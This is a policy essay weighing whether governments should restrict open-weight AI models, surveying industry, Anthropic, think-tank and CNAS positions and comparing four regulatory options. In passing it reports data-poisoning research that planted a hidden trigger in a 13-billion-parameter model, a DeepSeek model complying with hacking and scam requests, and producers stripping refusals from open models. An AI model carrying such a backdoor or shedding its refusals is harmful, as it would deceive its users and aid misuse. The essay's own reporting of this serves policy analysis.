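On 24 July, shortly after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published an open letter supporting open weights, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

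*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement on Microsoft's website, defends open weights on economic and security grounds. It argues that they let a small company build on an advanced model without training one, and let customers change suppliers without losing what they have built. The signatories concede that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights", because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because many outside researchers can find flaws that one company would miss. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the government to pay for computing and shared research tools, and to tie any protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

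Many signatories would profit from this. The Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small AI builders, and that Meta can give models away because it earns its money from advertising. Venice, which sells access to models that almost never refuse requests, also signed.

Anthropic did not sign. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on its website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models "a public good" as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he considers this danger the same whether or not the weights are public. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he argues that forbidding American companies to use Chinese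 models would do nothing to prevent them, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing these crimes.

Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

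Amodei and the signatories differ most over who gains more from wide access. The signatories expect defenders to gain more, while Amodei thinks attackers could just as easily. His example is biology, where he fears a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years. The signatories' examples come mostly from software, where defenders can fix a flaw within days. Both could be right about their own examples, which is a reason to judge models by their specific capabilities rather than by whether they are open.

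Amodei has a commercial interest too. The Next Web notes that the White House accuses Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, so Anthropic has a direct grievance. The Hindustan Times adds that chip controls and compulsory tests favour companies that already have a lot of computing power. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show that either is wrong.

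### What happens to a model that fails

Amodei's post doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails a compulsory test. MacCarthy would outlaw any model that fails, whether open or closed, though he calls a ban on open models as such "a terrible idea". He considers publishing the weights a business decision that should not excuse a company from reducing its model's risks.

One objection to banning models is that only criminals would then have them. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns despite the same objection. The comparison is weak because someone has to make or smuggle each additional gun, while anyone can copy a file at almost no cost. He also mentions copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which are closer comparisons to model weights. Bans on those files have made them riskier to obtain but have not eliminated them.

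MacCarthy also argues that if every model had to meet American safety rules before being sold in the United States, Chinese developers would have a reason to cooperate and American negotiators would have something to offer. The administration gave up this leverage by reportedly exempting open models from review. The incentive would be strongest for companies such as Z.ai that sell through American cloud services, and weaker for developers that earn nothing from their American downloads.

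In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that the US government is regulating the wrong thing. It says officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 for fraudulent access to Anthropic's service and the use of restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand, neither of which depends on whether Moonshot publishes the model's weights. The center wants a mix of open and closed models and an end to export controls that fail to achieve their aims and cause serious harm.

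The Thai servers are ambiguous evidence about those controls. If the accusation is true, Moonshot got around the controls, which supports the center's position, but it also went to some trouble to use American chips, which supports Amodei's claim that Chinese developers need them.

The center also argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. This is true of hosted models, including open ones on a rented server, but not of copies that people run at home.

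### Countries that depend on other countries' models

CNAS researchers study how the dispute looks to governments that can't build leading models themselves. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Daniel Remler of CNAS, a former State Department adviser, as saying that the Anthropic order had left the industry "kind of frozen in place". It also quotes Saif Khan, a former US official, who expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to the leading American ones, "at least on the margin". Neither was defending the Chinese models, and Remler and his colleagues argue in the commentary "Test, Standardize, Restrict" (CNAS, 2026) that the most durable answer is to go on the offensive against China's AI developers.

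*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, sets out the case for poorer countries in more detail. Its author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, advises the government of Brazil's Federal District. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had specialised AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Most governments cannot train a leading model, but many can download a small one and adapt it on ordinary servers.

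Gomes expects that if rich countries restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will use unapproved tools, governments will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to suppliers outside Western regulation. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions on technology they want, but neither measures what users do when a model's weights are unavailable.

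Gomes also considers the objection that poorer countries can wait for prices to fall. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He replies that cheap access to a foreign company's server still leaves a country dependent on that company and doesn't let it adapt the model to its own laws and language.

Gomes proposes building checks into AI chips instead of restricting open models. The chips would record large training runs, report regularly to an oversight body and tie the most capable models to approved installations to prevent unauthorised copying. He says these rules would not limit how people deploy models. That is hard to accept for the most capable ones, because not everyone could download and use a model that runs only on approved installations. The chips would also do little about altered models small enough to run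 on existing laptops.

Open weights can also create dependence. Lawfare compares China's open models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to Ethiopia, which needed years and a second, competing Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. A government that builds its services on Alibaba's Qwen keeps the version it has but relies on the company for improvements. According to the Atlantic Council, Alibaba kept its flagship models closed from late 2025 and announced a return to open weights only in July 2026, days after President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS (2026) thinks China's draft export controls may signal that the country's long support for open weights is weakening.

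### Would restriction push users towards Chinese models?

Opponents of restriction often argue that it would backfire. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that stopping American open releases would not slow China and would steer the world towards Chinese models. This argument holds only if the rule would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, users would switch to Chinese models, and those models would be neither safer nor easier to monitor.

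At present, it is mostly true that US restrictions would bind American developers but not foreign ones. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* notes that foreign open models will remain available however Washington regulates American developers. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, lists Beijing's reasons for wanting Chinese releases to continue, including protection against American chip bans, a larger market for Chinese chips and influence over technical standards in poorer countries. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observes that people have predicted a Chinese clampdown since January 2025, yet the releases have continued.

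An American restriction on open models would currently be one-sided, but China's draft export controls could change that. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the government promises simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. Chinese developers will remain free to publish if nearly every open release gets such a licence, but if officials hold back the most capable models, both countries would be restricting open releases.

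There is less evidence that users would switch. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security, and developers have made more than 200,000 models from Qwen. These figures show that good substitutes exist. But users chose them while American models were freely available, so the figures don't show what people would do after a restriction.

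Suppose the US government stopped Meta from publishing Muse Spark 1.2, which a hospital had planned to run privately. The hospital could choose Qwen, a Chinese model. It could also use an older Llama, a model from the French company Mistral, or Inkling, a large open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. If it cared more about quality than privacy, it could pay for a closed model. Only choosing Qwen would shift the hospital to a Chinese model, and a rule that covered only the most capable models would leave most of the other options available.

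The Atlantic Council describes Inkling as the strongest open model from a Western company but says it still trails the best Chinese ones. Users who want the most capable open model therefore already have a reason to choose a Chinese one, which limits both how many more users an American restriction could drive to Chinese models and how much danger it could prevent.

The claim about safety is right for official versions. According to CNAS, one DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, adds that hidden flaws are hard to find in any downloaded model. He cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a secret trigger in a model with 13 billion weights. Moving to Chinese models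 would therefore make things worse for people who use a model without modifying it.

The developer's nationality matters much less to someone who wants an altered copy. Once a producer has removed the refusals, Llama and Qwen models will both answer nearly everything, and neither sends any record to its developer when it runs offline. If American companies stopped publishing open models, governments would also lose the chance to ask a company like Meta how it tested a model before release. Meta has reasons to answer that Moonshot does not.

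The displacement argument is therefore a strong objection to banning all American open models, since a ban would remove many useful ones while altered copies of Chinese models stayed online. It is a much weaker objection to holding back one American model that is clearly more dangerous than anything already public.

### How much delay a restriction could buy

A restriction could be worthwhile even if a Chinese company eventually published an equally capable model. Suppose that in March an American developer finishes a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and that the first comparable Chinese release would come in September. Keeping the American weights private would give governments six months to prepare. They could close gaps in DNA screening in that time, but probably could not develop vaccines. If the danger were hacking, software companies could use closed models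 during those months to find and repair flaws.

The delay might be shorter if a Chinese company could distil the model through the developer's public service, or longer if Chinese developers would otherwise have learned from the published weights. Developers build on each other's open models. For example, Thinking Machines disclosed that it used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in some of Inkling's training. But an American restriction would delay very little at present, because the best open models are already Chinese. It would matter if an American company planned to publish a model well ahead of them.

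Evaluators could test which side is right by removing the refusals from the best American and foreign open models and giving them the same tests in biology and hacking. If an unreleased American model is no better than a Chinese one already online, withholding it achieves almost nothing. If it is far better, evaluators could estimate how long it would take Chinese developers to match it, based on how long they took to close similar gaps before.

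Hosting companies could also show how many users switch when a model disappears. For example, OpenRouter's records might show how many customers moved to Chinese open models while Fable was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July, and how many came back. This test would be imperfect because Fable was a closed model and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Finally, governments would have to show that they use the time gained, because a six-month delay only postpones the harm when nobody improves DNA screening or installs more software updates.

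### Four policies compared

Governments have four broad choices. They can leave publication unrestricted, or monitor capabilities and misuse without blocking any release. They can require tests for every model above a capability threshold and block the release of those that fail. Or they can prohibit the publication of every model above the threshold, without assessing whether each one is dangerous.

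| Policy | What it would prevent | Who would bear the burden | Could a government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | No releases | The public, through any added misuse, and whoever pays for other defences | It can change the rule, but can't recall models published in the meantime |
| Monitoring only | No releases, though early warnings could prevent some harm | Mainly government testers | The same |
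| Testing above a threshold | Publication of models that fail, where the developer obeys the law | A few large developers, and users who wait for results | It can clear a model later, but can't withdraw one that it passed by mistake |
| Prohibition above a threshold | Publication of all models above the threshold, where the developer obeys the law | Large developers, and everyone who would have used the harmless models among them | It can lift the ban, but users may have settled on foreign models |

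The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, which argues against restricting the publication of open models because government restrictions currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. That is plausible for the models available so far, since investigators have documented little misuse of altered language models. It is a weaker basis for a permanent policy, because the first serious case of misuse could involve a model that nobody can withdraw from circulation.

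Monitoring costs little and restricts nobody, and any threshold for restricting models has to be based on the measurements that monitoring produces. But the policy NTIA recommended in 2024 would not, on its own, let officials stop a company from publishing a model that they had good evidence was dangerous.

Testing lets governments act on such evidence, but its usefulness depends heavily on the quality of the test. CNAS warns that officials still lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and that an open model which clears "a badly drawn line" will spread worldwide. Fedasiuk proposes that models on American cloud services meet minimum scores on tests such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks. This would help customers who use official versions, but a test for deciding whether to publish the weights would also have to cover altered copies.

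Testing could also increase the number of American open models. The Manhattan Institute suggests protecting leading AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers abroad would then have a more dependable alternative to Qwen. The institute admits that few models may be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

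A ban on open models is simpler to enforce because nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. But a ban based on general ability would also catch a model that writes excellent software and knows almost no biology. In the United States, a ban would face a serious constitutional challenge. Because comparable Chinese models are already public, it would also take useful models from law-abiding users while denying attackers very little.

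Of the four, testing fits the evidence best, provided that officials say in advance what result would stop a release. They will sometimes be wrong. If they hold back a harmless model in March and a better test clears it in June, users lose three months, but if they clear a dangerous one, thousands of people may have copies before anyone discovers the mistake. Officials therefore have reason to be stricter with models that could help cause mass casualties than with models most likely to be misused for fraud. Caution also does more harm the longer it lasts. For example, a government that has spent three years building its health service on Qwen won't rebuild it just because Washington has lifted a ban.
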